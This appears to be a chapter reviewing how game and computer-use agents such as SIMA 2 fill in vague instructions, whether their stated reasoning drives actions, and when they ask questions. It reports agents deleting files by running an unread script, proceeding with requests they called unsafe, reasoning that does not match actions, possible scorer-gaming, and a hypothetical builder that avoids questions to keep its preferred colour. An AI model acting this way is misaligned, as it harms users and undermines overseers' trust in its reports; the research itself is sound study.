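Like ALFRED, the benchmarks built from it accept any mug, which means that the score doesn't depend on which one the agent took.

Suppose a kitchen contains a white, a blue and a red mug, and the goal is "put a clean mug in the coffee maker". One agent always takes the blue mug, another takes the nearest, and a third picks at random. If they all clean the mug and put it in the coffee maker, each scores 100%. The first agent's habit could be a learned prior, a preference or a quirk of its vision system, but the score doesn't reveal it.

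ALFRED's path-weighted score gives a little more information about how an agent chooses between objects. When the agent's route is longer than the planner's demonstration, the score multiplies success by the demonstration's length divided by the route's length. If the demonstration took 50 steps and an agent succeeded in 60 because it walked past the nearest mug to reach a blue one, it would score 83%. An agent that spent ten extra steps searching for a mug would get the same score, so a low score doesn't show whether an agent prefers certain objects or searches poorly.

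The missing information would be easy to collect. The simulator tracks every object separately, and RoboAgent's records already use labels such as "Ladle 1". A researcher would need to log which mug the agent picked up and the colour and distance of every other mug it could have chosen. This would help distinguish a preference for blue mugs from a tendency to take the nearest one. ALFRED places objects at random and gives each kind several shapes, textures and colours, so its existing tasks would provide much of the variation needed.

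## How a language model inside the agent completes a vague request

FILM completes a vague goal by choosing one of seven task types and filling in a few blanks. A language model can write the completed goal as an ordinary sentence, so it can also specify details that programmers didn't provide blanks for.

### SIMA 2 puts its target into words

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model, with further training on gameplay. While playing, it repeats three steps:

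1. It receives the latest image of the screen and adds it to a history of recent images, the player's messages, and its own earlier reasoning and replies.
2. It writes text in a fixed format. The text can include private reasoning, a message to the player, and a short run of key presses and mouse movements.
3. A program separates these parts and carries out the key presses and mouse movements in the game.

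In an example from *SIMA 2*, a player types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." Before moving, the agent writes that it has identified the red house down the street on the right as the target. It then replies to the player and goes there. If only one house is red, the agent only has to work out that "ripe tomato" means red. If there were two, it would also have to choose between them in its reasoning, which would fill in a detail the player left out.

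With z for the written reasoning, the agent's behaviour is again an average:

π(a | o, x) = Σ_z p(z | o, x) π(a | o, x, z)

Unlike STEVE-1's prior, SIMA 2 sees the screen when it chooses z, so it can pick from the houses actually there. But its key presses can also depend directly on the instruction and the screen, as the last term of the formula shows, so it could write a sensible reason and then act on something else.

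SIMA 2 doesn't have to write reasoning at every step. Told to "collect wood", it might write that it needs a tree and then walk to one without explaining why it chose that tree. Small choices like this can appear only in its key presses, as they did in the first SIMA.

### Where SIMA 2's defaults come from

Some defaults come from the text and images that Gemini learned from before it played any games. The developers once gave the agent a sketch of a tree and told it to find one and "interact with it in an appropriate way". The agent chopped down a tree. The command didn't specify the interaction, so walking up to the tree to inspect it might also have counted. Players of survival games mostly chop trees, so Gemini's general knowledge and the gameplay recordings would both lead the agent to chop, and one example can't show which mattered more.

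General knowledge isn't enough to play well. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Most of the skill therefore comes from the added training, which consists largely of human recordings, so the agent also learns players' habits of choosing particular trees, routes and tools. The developers mixed ordinary Gemini training data into SIMA 2's training data to preserve abilities such as reasoning, and this probably also preserves Gemini's general expectations about what people want.

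The recordings show what players did but not what they were thinking, so the developers created what they call bridge data. They selected a relatively small number of recordings in which a player carried out a single instruction, and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fit the scene and the player's actions.

Gemini Pro supplies the reasons for a player's actions afterwards, which is a form of hindsight labelling. For example, a player told to "collect wood" might pass a birch and chop an oak out of habit, and Gemini Pro might write that the oak is bigger and will give more wood. SIMA 2 then learns to produce similar sentences before walking to an oak, although the data doesn't include the player's actual reason. The agent's stated reasons may therefore reflect how Gemini Pro describes a sensible player's reasoning.

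Bridge data can still teach the agent to act on its reasoning, even though Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning in the examples after the actions. In each example the reasoning is placed before the actions and is supposed to match them, so it helps the agent predict what to do next.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. If the agent writes "I'll use the nearest tree" and succeeds, this stage may reinforce both the sentence and the walk to the tree, even if the sentence didn't influence the walk.

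### Why SIMA 2 stands still

Once an agent has finished a task, it has no instruction left to follow. An agent with its own goals might then pursue them, so one that stands still may seem to have no goals of its own.

SIMA 2 stands still after finishing a task because its developers put periods of inactivity in the bridge data. They did this because a player can't easily give the next instruction to an agent that has wandered off. Some of their tests also require the on-screen sign of success to stay visible for several seconds, which favours an agent that pauses when it appears to have finished.

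Standing still is therefore a default the agent learns in training. An agent with no aims beyond its instructions and one with a slight preference for gathering wood would both learn from these examples to stand still, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. An observer would learn more from an agent that kept gathering wood despite the training, although the training might have failed.

Activity is weak evidence too, since imitation alone can explain why the first SIMA's no-language agent gathered resources unasked.

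### One model proposes tasks and another scores them

SIMA 2 can also practise in games it has never played, with little human involvement. One Gemini model, the task setter, proposes a task the agent can probably do in its current situation. The agent tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

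SIMA 2's developers had the agent practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game they had kept out of its training. At first it succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as "Gather the berries". After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. The same model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the agent may have improved partly by learning what that model scores highly. But it also acquired real skills. In a separate test, after practising tasks that Gemini had proposed, it built a shelter within an hour by following a person's instructions, which the original SIMA 2 couldn't do.

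The scoring affects how the agent fills in missing details. The pass-or-fail reward in the corner example was the same for every corner, but Gemini's scoring guide also covers "directedness", which means not taking unnecessary actions. A builder that walks past the nearest corner to use a farther one might therefore score lower, even though the player would have accepted either. The developers adjusted the guide to agree with human judgements on a small set of videos, so this preference for directness is partly a human one.

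The choice of training tasks also affects how an agent completes a vague request. The developers asked the task setter, Gemini, to concentrate on skills that help a player progress, including gathering, crafting and building, but Gemini chose the particular tasks. An agent trained this way practises gathering and building far more often than watching the sunset. If a player later told it to "do something useful", it would probably gather or build. This could reflect a liking for those activities, but it could equally be a prior learned from the tasks Gemini selected as worthwhile.

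### Four agents and one dragon

In October 2026, four agents running Gemini 4 Argon received a goal that left almost everything open. They had to defeat the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They controlled their characters by writing short programs and read the results as text, without seeing the screen or pressing keys.

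A single paragraph stated the goal, permitted any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to decide how to share the work. Their general instructions also told them to check their results, build reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly, but did not explain how to win. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs.

The agents settled their roles in the game's chat. Ten minutes in, janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute auratian replied with a different plan. Soon janesick was making tools, auratian was preparing a portal, gyldenia was looking for food and supplies, and bulicame was mining diamonds. All four were copies of the same model, so their different roles must have come from their circumstances, their messages to each other, or chance, rather than from different built-in preferences.

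Minecraft's rules determine many of the subgoals. Players need Eyes of Ender to reach the dragon, for example, and have to collect two rare materials to make them. The agents had more freedom in how they met these subgoals. To collect one of the materials safely, three of them built shelters with ceilings too low for the tall monsters that drop it. To find the dragon's portal, janesick threw two Eyes from different places and calculated where their paths crossed, which was 43 metres from the portal room.

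They also decided which risks to take. auratian drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes, and bulicame recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. The agents died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per player. Some deaths were deliberate. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes so that the empty area would unload and the dragon would reset.

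A person who asks for the dragon to be killed may or may not mind 605 deaths, and the stated goal set no penalty for them. The agents' willingness to die doesn't necessarily show a preference for risk. A dead player returns to a bed and can try again, human players also use the void as a shortcut, and the model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so it is unknown which of these choices the model would usually make.

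The players ran only 56 more programs in roughly the next day and didn't start another project of similar scale. This is weak evidence about what they would do with no goal, because their one stated goal was already complete.

### When a guess does harm

Agents that operate ordinary computers also have to fill in missing details, and their mistakes can be much more serious than a wrong guess about a corner in Minecraft. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 of which were ambiguous or left out important details.

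One vague request is to run a script that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading its contents, and that script deleted all the files.

Another language model judged whether each agent showed an intention to do something undesirable and whether it carried this out. On the ambiguous tasks, the nine models showed such an intention 74.0% of the time and carried it out 42.6% of the time. Over all 90 tasks, the figures were 80.8% and 41.3%. The table shows six models' results on the ambiguous tasks.

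| Model | Showed the intention | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 56.6% |

Llama's low figure in the last column probably reflects a lack of skill, since the small model failed to complete many of the actions it intended. These rates come from models that are now old, and they don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour.

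In the script task, a model can delete files unintentionally because it expects a script with a suitable name to do what the user wants. That expectation is usually reasonable, but the mistake is to run the script without reading it when reading would have taken seconds and the possible loss was large. In some other cases, the agents seemed too deferential. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked.

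An agent's guesses about a vague request depend partly on how it has been told to work. When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4 showed an undesirable intention fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. GPT-4.1's share fell from 84.4% to 44.4%.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in newer models, although its benchmark tests harmless requests in dangerous settings, such as phishing sites, rather than ambiguous requests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. This rose to 92.7% in a system that split each task into parts, because the parts hid the context that would have revealed the danger. Splitting a task can remove information the model needs to fill in a request sensibly, and so can cutting SIMA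 2's recordings into single instructions.

### Do the stated reasons cause the choices?

If SIMA 2 wrote "I'll use blue because it matches the house", a researcher could take that as its reason for choosing blue only if the sentence reported what actually produced the choice. Shayegani and colleagues found cases where a model's written reasoning clearly didn't explain its action. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a command giving every user full access to some files was insecure and that a safer one existed, then ran the insecure command. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements.

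The best evidence that written reasoning can determine which object an agent acts on comes from DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short passage of reasoning before each group of movements. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested it on LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. When they replaced the objects in the instructions, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", the policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 11.5%. They then kept the wrong instructions but inserted the reasoning that the policy writes when given the correct ones. Success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks. Only the inserted reasoning still named the original goal, so it must have changed what the robot did.

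Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result with a version of the same policy. They changed only the reasoning, not the instructions. The robot succeeded in 86% of 100 episodes with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning, and these differences could easily be chance. When the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved the right way only 9.0% of the time. It moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time and otherwise barely moved. Some of the times it barely moved may be harmless, since the policy can write that it will grasp an object while the arm is still approaching it.

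The two results are compatible. In Karnik and colleagues' test, the policy could still read the goal from the instruction, so it could succeed without its reasoning. In the other experiment, only the reasoning contained the right goal. An underspecified command is somewhat like the second case, because the reasoning may be the only text that supplies the missing detail. But the scene can also determine that detail, and then the reasoning may describe a choice the agent would have made anyway.

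The answer also depends on the model. Karnik and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one case, it detected the green light for traffic going straight but missed the yellow arrow for its own turn. When they replaced its reasoning with a correct version, the car slowed to a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, correcting the model's reasoning lowered the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

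Training that rewards only results may do little to make a model's stated reasons match how it chose its actions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared driving models from the Alpamayo family before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The model trained with reinforcement learning often chose better routes even when its reasoning had not improved or had got worse. They also point out that reasoning can fit the scene and the action perfectly and still be a rationalisation, if the model chose the action some other way. This is a particular concern for SIMA 2, because its bridge data consist of plausible reasons that another model added afterwards.

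A simple test would be to change "red house" to "blue house" in SIMA 2's reasoning and see where the agent goes, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report such a test. The paper's examples do show that what the agent writes about itself can follow directly from an instruction. In one, a player told SIMA 2, working with Gemini Pro, to do the opposite of everything the player said. When the player finished with "Was nice to play!", the agent replied that it had not enjoyed playing.

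Asking a model about its choices afterwards can work better than these cases suggest. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices made by 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character's choices followed random weights for features like ceiling height, but the training data never stated those weights. When asked how heavily it weighed each feature, the model gave answers that had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. Before this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the model to report the weights accurately for some characters raised the correlation for others to 0.74.

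However, a model can follow a pattern before it can describe it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model and checked it during training. Early on, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A builder could therefore consistently use blue and still describe that habit wrongly.

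Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish an accurate report from one caused by the process it describes. A builder that has learned that builders usually favour blue might correctly say that it does too, without any access to its own reasons. To look for a causal connection, they measured which parts of a model mattered for making choices and which mattered for reporting them. The average similarity between the two was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. This kind of test requires access to a model's internals, and Google DeepMind has released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview.

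## Asking instead of assuming

An agent that can talk can ask about what a command leaves out instead of guessing. But questions take time, and a player who has to approve every block of a tower gains little from the agent's help.

### When a question is worth its cost

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant around a rule that goes back to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Slightly rearranged, the rule is to ask if

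Σ_m p(m) max_a E[G(a) | m] − max_a E[G(a)] > c

Here G(a) is how well action a serves the speaker, m is a possible answer, p(m) is how likely the agent thinks that answer is, and c is the penalty for asking the question. The first term is the result the agent expects if it hears the answer before choosing its best action. The second is the result it expects from its best action now. Their difference is the value of the information.

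Suppose a player says "build a tower" and has either blue or red in mind. The builder scores 1 for the right colour and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 if it asks a question. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the player wants blue, building in blue now scores 0.6 on average. Asking first guarantees the right colour, which adds 0.4 to the average score. That is more than the 0.1 lost by asking, so the builder should ask. If it is 95% sure of blue, asking adds only 0.05, so it should start building.

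The builder can only use its own estimate of these chances. Suppose it learned from its training data that 95% of people who don't mention a colour want blue, but half of the people it now works for want red. It still values the answer at 0.05, so it never asks and gets 50 of every 100 towers wrong. If it had asked every time, it would have got all 100 right, with a total penalty of 10 for the questions. It also won't discover its mistake unless somebody complains.

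Cloned builders may be especially prone to assuming instead of asking because, as Ortega and colleagues showed, they can treat their own moves as evidence about the goal. Once a builder has set off towards one corner, each step will make a question seem less useful.

The value of an answer also depends on how bad a mistake would be. An agent that is 99% sure is still justified in asking if a mistake would delete files worth 100 on the same scale. If the player doesn't care about the colour, the answer is worth nothing, however unsure the builder is about which colour the player likes better.

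Finally, the player may be able to correct a mistake easily. Suppose complaining and rebuilding carry a total penalty of 0.15. A builder that is 60% sure of blue then loses 0.06 on average by starting at once (40% of 0.15), less than the 0.1 it would lose by asking.

### The first builders that asked

IGLU divided the problem into when to ask and what to ask. For the first part, a program read an instruction and predicted whether the annotator had marked it as unclear. The top three teams had an average F1 of 0.76, a score that gives equal weight to clear and unclear instructions. A program that called everything clear would have scored about 0.47.

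For the second part, the program ranked a pool of human-written questions, and its score was one divided by the position of the question the annotator had asked. The top three teams averaged 0.58, whereas a program that always put the annotator's question second would score 0.5. Mohanty and colleagues chose ranking over writing because several different questions can be reasonable, which makes written questions hard to score. Ranking doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since a program still loses marks if it ranks a sensible question about a different detail above the annotator's.

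These contests didn't require the program to build anything with the answer. In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) trained a builder to choose between building and asking. They first sorted all 4,904 messages from human builders in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into eight types. The builders asked for clarification 1,166 times, with questions such as "What color?", and asked the architect to check finished work 1,021 times. So people often built first and asked afterwards, which makes sense when blocks are easy to move.

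At each point in a game, the model of Shi and colleagues chose whether to build, ask a question or say something else, but it didn't write the question. It chose to ask in 64% of the cases where the human builder had asked, or 61% when it also had to learn to build. Judging by the published rates, only about a third of its decisions to ask matched a human question, and most of the rest came where the person had made some other remark. It may have asked so often partly because the researchers balanced the training data, which made questions more common there than in real games.

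A builder that copies when people ask needn't estimate what an answer is worth. Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, came closer to doing so with a builder based on IGLU's data:

1. The builder plans its blocks from the instruction alone.
2. Separate models guess some missing facts, such as how many blocks to place or which region to use.
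3. The builder plans again with each guess.
4. If a guess increases the number of blocks in the plan by enough, the builder asks about that fact.

This test is a rough version of the value-of-information rule, because a question is useful only if the answer could change what the builder does. But it counts blocks, so a guess that moved the whole tower to another corner would not trigger a question. Asking questions raised the average reward only slightly, from 1.26 to 1.29, and the blocks ended up slightly further from their targets. When the builder acted on its own guess about which direction to shift its blocks, without asking, its reward was 1.74.

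These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models can write their own questions.

### Rewarding a robot for good questions

In Ask-to-Act, a simulated household task, a user wants a particular green cup from a home with several cups, but says only "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a small vision and language model to search the rooms, question the user and fetch the right object. At each step, the model could choose one of 116 skills, such as picking up an apple, or ask a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, location or size. The researchers limited the questions so that they could score them, as in DialFRED and other earlier benchmarks.

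The agent learned by reinforcement, with this reward at each step:

r = 10 (task completed) + 2.5 (useful step completed) + r₃ (useful question) − 0.05 (question over the limit) − 0.01

A language model with full knowledge of the scene worked out beforehand which questions would identify the object. The rewards for asking those questions, r₃, add up to 1 over a task. The table shows the results in unfamiliar homes when the researchers left out some of the rewards.

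| What earned a reward | Success | Questions asked, as a multiple of the minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0% | 0 |
| Completing useful steps | 34.9% | 3.8 |
| Both, plus useful questions | 89.8% | 2.6 |

An agent that could not ask questions succeeded 33.7% of the time, about as often as a program that picked a cup at random (37.3%). So the agent in the second row asked many questions but apparently learned nothing from the answers.

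The designers had to reward the agent for the questions themselves. A reward for success alone would in principle make good questions worthwhile, because they lead to the right cup. But the untrained agent would have had to explore, ask the right things, interpret the answers and deliver the cup before receiving any reward, and it never did all of this. Because the questions were rewarded directly, they don't by themselves show that the trained agent was trying to find out what the user wanted.

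The reward also helps explain why the agent asked more than twice as many questions as it needed. An extra question reduces the reward by 0.06 and slightly delays later rewards, while success adds 10. By the value-of-information rule, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by even two percentage points.

On harder tasks, with more similar objects to tell apart, the agent succeeded 65.2% of the time. An agent trained to imitate computer-generated examples succeeded 34.1% of the time and asked fewer questions than the tasks required. GPT-4o reached 94.7% when it had a few worked examples and a written list of every object in the home, but only 19.8% when it had to rely on the robot's camera. Choosing a question is evidently much easier when the agent already knows which objects are in the home.

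### Assuming how somebody likes their eggs

A user who asks for an omelette may want it cooked in oil rather than butter, or may want the coffee served first. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents find out about such preferences. Its benchmark has eight breakfast tasks in a text-based kitchen and 16 simulated users, each with about 14 preferences, of which five or six matter for a typical task. A language model plays the user and answers any question the agent asks. All the agents below use Llama 3.1-70B, and the trained agent's training did not include these users.

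| Agent | User's preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Already knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Before training, the agent mostly assumed what the user wanted instead of asking. Patel and colleagues trained it using a teacher, a copy of the model that had access to the user's preferences. Whenever the teacher would have acted differently, for example by adding almonds to the cereal, the agent had to suggest a question that might have led it to the same action. The question went into the training data only if it made the teacher's action sufficiently more likely.

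They also trained a version on the teacher's actions without these questions. That agent asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the agent that never asked. The teacher didn't need to ask, so the student learned to act as if it already knew the user's preferences. A game agent could learn the same habit from recordings of players who understood each other without talking.

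Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later did better on ADAPT without any training. Before it starts cooking, their assistant repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several versions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. The assistant drafts some questions and simulates how a user with each set of wishes would answer.
3. It estimates how much better its plan would be after each answer.
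4. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts.

With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, the assistant satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%, roughly as many as the agent that asked before every action, while asking an eleventh as many questions. That is only about two questions per task, no more than the untrained agent in the table asked, so asking too little can't be the untrained agent's only problem. It may have asked about the wrong things or failed to use the answers, and the newer assistant may also plan better.

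Each question lowered this assistant's score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so it must have stopped asking because it expected almost no benefit from another answer. The agent given the preferences satisfied 65.5% of them, so there was probably more to learn. A confident prior may have kept the assistant from asking useful questions, but it also looks only one question ahead and can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

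In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer. Their assistant then asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. A version that tried to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not this would improve the answer, asked more questions for similar accuracy. More time to think did not make ordinary reasoning models better at judging when to ask. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved little.

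### What is known about SIMA 2's questions

*SIMA 2* states that the agent can ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, but the accompanying example shows the agent answering a question from the player. In No Man's Sky, the player asks what some egg-shaped objects are made of, and the agent walks over, reads the on-screen label and reports that they are plants containing carbon.

SIMA 2 could plausibly ask clarifying questions, because Gemini can. In reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for completing tasks and for answering questions correctly. If the program that checks a task accepts wood from any tree, asking "Which tree?" earns no reward and uses up time. This training could therefore make the agent ask fewer questions, unless the additional rewards for following instructions counteract the effect.

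### "What's 6?"

Training and examples can also lead a model to ask useless questions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten sample conversations about sums such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer asked for the values of the two unknown letters and then gave the answer. They then gave Gopher new sums with zero to three unknowns.

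Gopher generally asked for the values it needed when there were one, two or three unknowns. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, which had no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user said that 6 was 6. Its instructions were to give the result once it knew all the values. The question couldn't provide any useful information, but every sample conversation had included a question before the answer.

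Shah and colleagues describe Gopher as pursuing the unintended goal of asking the user at least one question before answering. By their definition, this means only that Gopher's behaviour is consistent with that goal. They say the model needn't represent the goal or want to pursue it. Gopher's habit came from ten examples in a prompt, and it would presumably have disappeared with different examples.

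A researcher who tested Gopher only on sums with unknowns would have concluded that it asked exactly when it lacked information. The test also has to include cases where the agent has all the information it needs, so that researchers can tell whether it asks out of habit or in response to uncertainty.

### What an agent's questions reveal

An agent that relies on a learned prior about what speakers want should ask more questions when the prior doesn't clearly favour one answer. The trained agent in *ADAPT* behaved somewhat like this, asking more questions when more of the user's preferences applied to the task, whereas the untrained agents asked roughly the same number each time.

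An agent with a stake in the outcome would ask differently. Suppose a builder values pleasing the player at 1, as before, but also gets 0.8 from any blue tower. It still obeys if the player says "red", because pleasing the player is worth more to it than a blue tower. The table compares its gain from asking about the colour with that of a builder that has no stake.

| Chance that the player wants blue | Gain from asking, no stake | Gain from asking, prefers blue |
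|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1, the builder with no colour preference asks in the four middle rows. The builder that prefers blue asks only at 40% and 20%. At 60% and 80% it builds in blue without asking, because the answer might be "red" and it would then have to give up its preferred colour. It never disobeys an instruction, but it avoids asking when blue is likely enough to be the intended colour.

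If blue were worth more than 1 to the builder, it would build in blue whatever the player said, so it would have no reason to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, in general, an answer has no value to an agent that would act the same way whatever the answer was.

A learned prior can produce the same lopsided pattern of questions as a preference for blue. Suppose a builder has no color preference, but its training makes it overestimate the odds of blue by a factor of four. When the true chance of blue is 80%, it believes the chance is 94% and doesn't ask, but when the true chance is 5%, it believes the chance is 17% and asks. The pattern is therefore evidence of a preference only if researchers also know what the builder expects the player to say.

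## When a default would count as a preference

A builder's expectations about the player affect its choice of colour as well as its questions. To keep those expectations apart from anything the builder favours for itself, suppose it completes a command with goal g with this probability:

P(g | o, x) ∝ p(g | o, x) · exp(β u(g))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for every goal and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. As in the averaging formula, o is the scene and x is the instruction, but p(g | o, x) is now the probability the builder gives to the speaker meaning g. In the second factor, u(g) is the builder's own ranking of g, and β is how strongly that ranking affects its choices. If β is zero, its choices depend only on what it thinks the speaker means. If the command rules g out, p(g | o, x) is zero, so this kind of builder never disobeys, however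 highly it ranks g.

Like the averaging formula, this describes behaviour and not separate parts of a network.

### What a count of towers can't show

Counting towers under one command in one scene measures only the product of the two factors. For example, if one builder thinks red twice as likely as another does, relative to the other colours, but its βu(red) is lower by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the two differences cancel. Both build red towers equally often, although the first likes red less.

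Suppose that when a command names no colour, the people in the recordings build in red 40% of the time and in blue 30%, while an agent trained on the recordings builds in red 60% of the time and in blue 25%. The agent's odds of red over blue are 60/25 = 2.4, which is 1.8 times the people's odds of 40/30 = 1.33. In logarithms, the excess is ln 2.4 − ln 1.33, or about 0.59.

A preference with β(u(red) − u(blue)) = 0.59 would explain this, but so would a sharpened prior. If the agent has no preference but raises the people's probabilities to the power k before rescaling them, (40/30)^k must equal 2.4, so k is about 3. A sampling setting that favours more likely actions has this effect if the agent picks the colour in a single step.

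The agent may also have learned a prior that doesn't match the recordings. If it estimates that speakers mean red eight times as often as blue, but builds in red only 2.4 times as often as in blue, it prefers blue.

The other four colours help a little in distinguishing simple sharpening from a preference. Suppose people used green 25% of the time and the last three colours 5% between them. Cubing all the probabilities and rescaling gives 60% red, 25% blue and 15% green, which fits the agent well. If people instead used the four other colours equally, cubing gives 69% red, 29% blue and only 2% for the rest. The agent uses other colours 15% of the time, so simple sharpening would be wrong in that case. A preference can fit either case, because u can take a separate value for every colour.

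Sharpening is more complicated for details that take many steps, such as height, because favouring likely moves doesn't necessarily produce likely towers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that training language models to produce their own likeliest outputs pushes them towards short ones, because each extra word multiplies the output's probability by a number below 1. A builder trained this way might stop building early, and an observer could mistake its low towers for a preference.

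### How rewards produce the same formula

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can give a policy a factor just like exp(β u(g)). Write π₀ for the starting policy, r(g) for the reward for outcome g and w for the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

average of r(g) − w · KL(π, π₀)

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ_g π(g) ln(π(g)/π₀(g)) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

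π*(g) ∝ π₀(g) · exp(r(g)/w)

To see why, call the rescaling constant Z. Training then maximises w ln Z − w · KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run of states, which would include building a tower over many moves.

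The starting policy replaces p, and r/w replaces βu. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an extra reward of 0.059 for red towers would account for the full excess of 0.59. This extra reward could be accidental, for example if a model that scores videos recognises red towers slightly more reliably. Part of u may therefore be left over from training rewards that the agent no longer receives.

It is debatable whether such a leftover is a preference. Korbak and colleagues interpret exp(r/w) as evidence, and π* as the starting policy updated on that evidence. If human raters scored red towers higher because players usually want red, the reward carried information about speakers, and its effect belongs with p. If the extra reward was unrelated to what speakers want, and the agent keeps favouring red even when a speaker seems to want another colour, the reward's effect fits the definition of a preference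 much better.

A default can go against the reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, in a choice between two options, the starting policy's bias carries over into the trained policy. Suppose raters choose blue over red 55% of the time, and the designers convert those choices into rewards in the standard way, with w = 1. If the starting policy favours red by 40 to 30, the trained agent's odds of red over blue are (40/30) × (45/55) = 1.09, so it still builds more red towers than blue ones.

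Training on rewards can also sharpen a prior. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of written answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a language model without such training assigns a higher probability. If the reward includes α ln π₀(g) for typicality, the ideal policy raises π₀ to the power 1 + α/w. The paper estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. With α = 0.6 and w = 0.3, the exponent would be 3, as in the red and blue example, though the estimates of α come from written answers, not towers.

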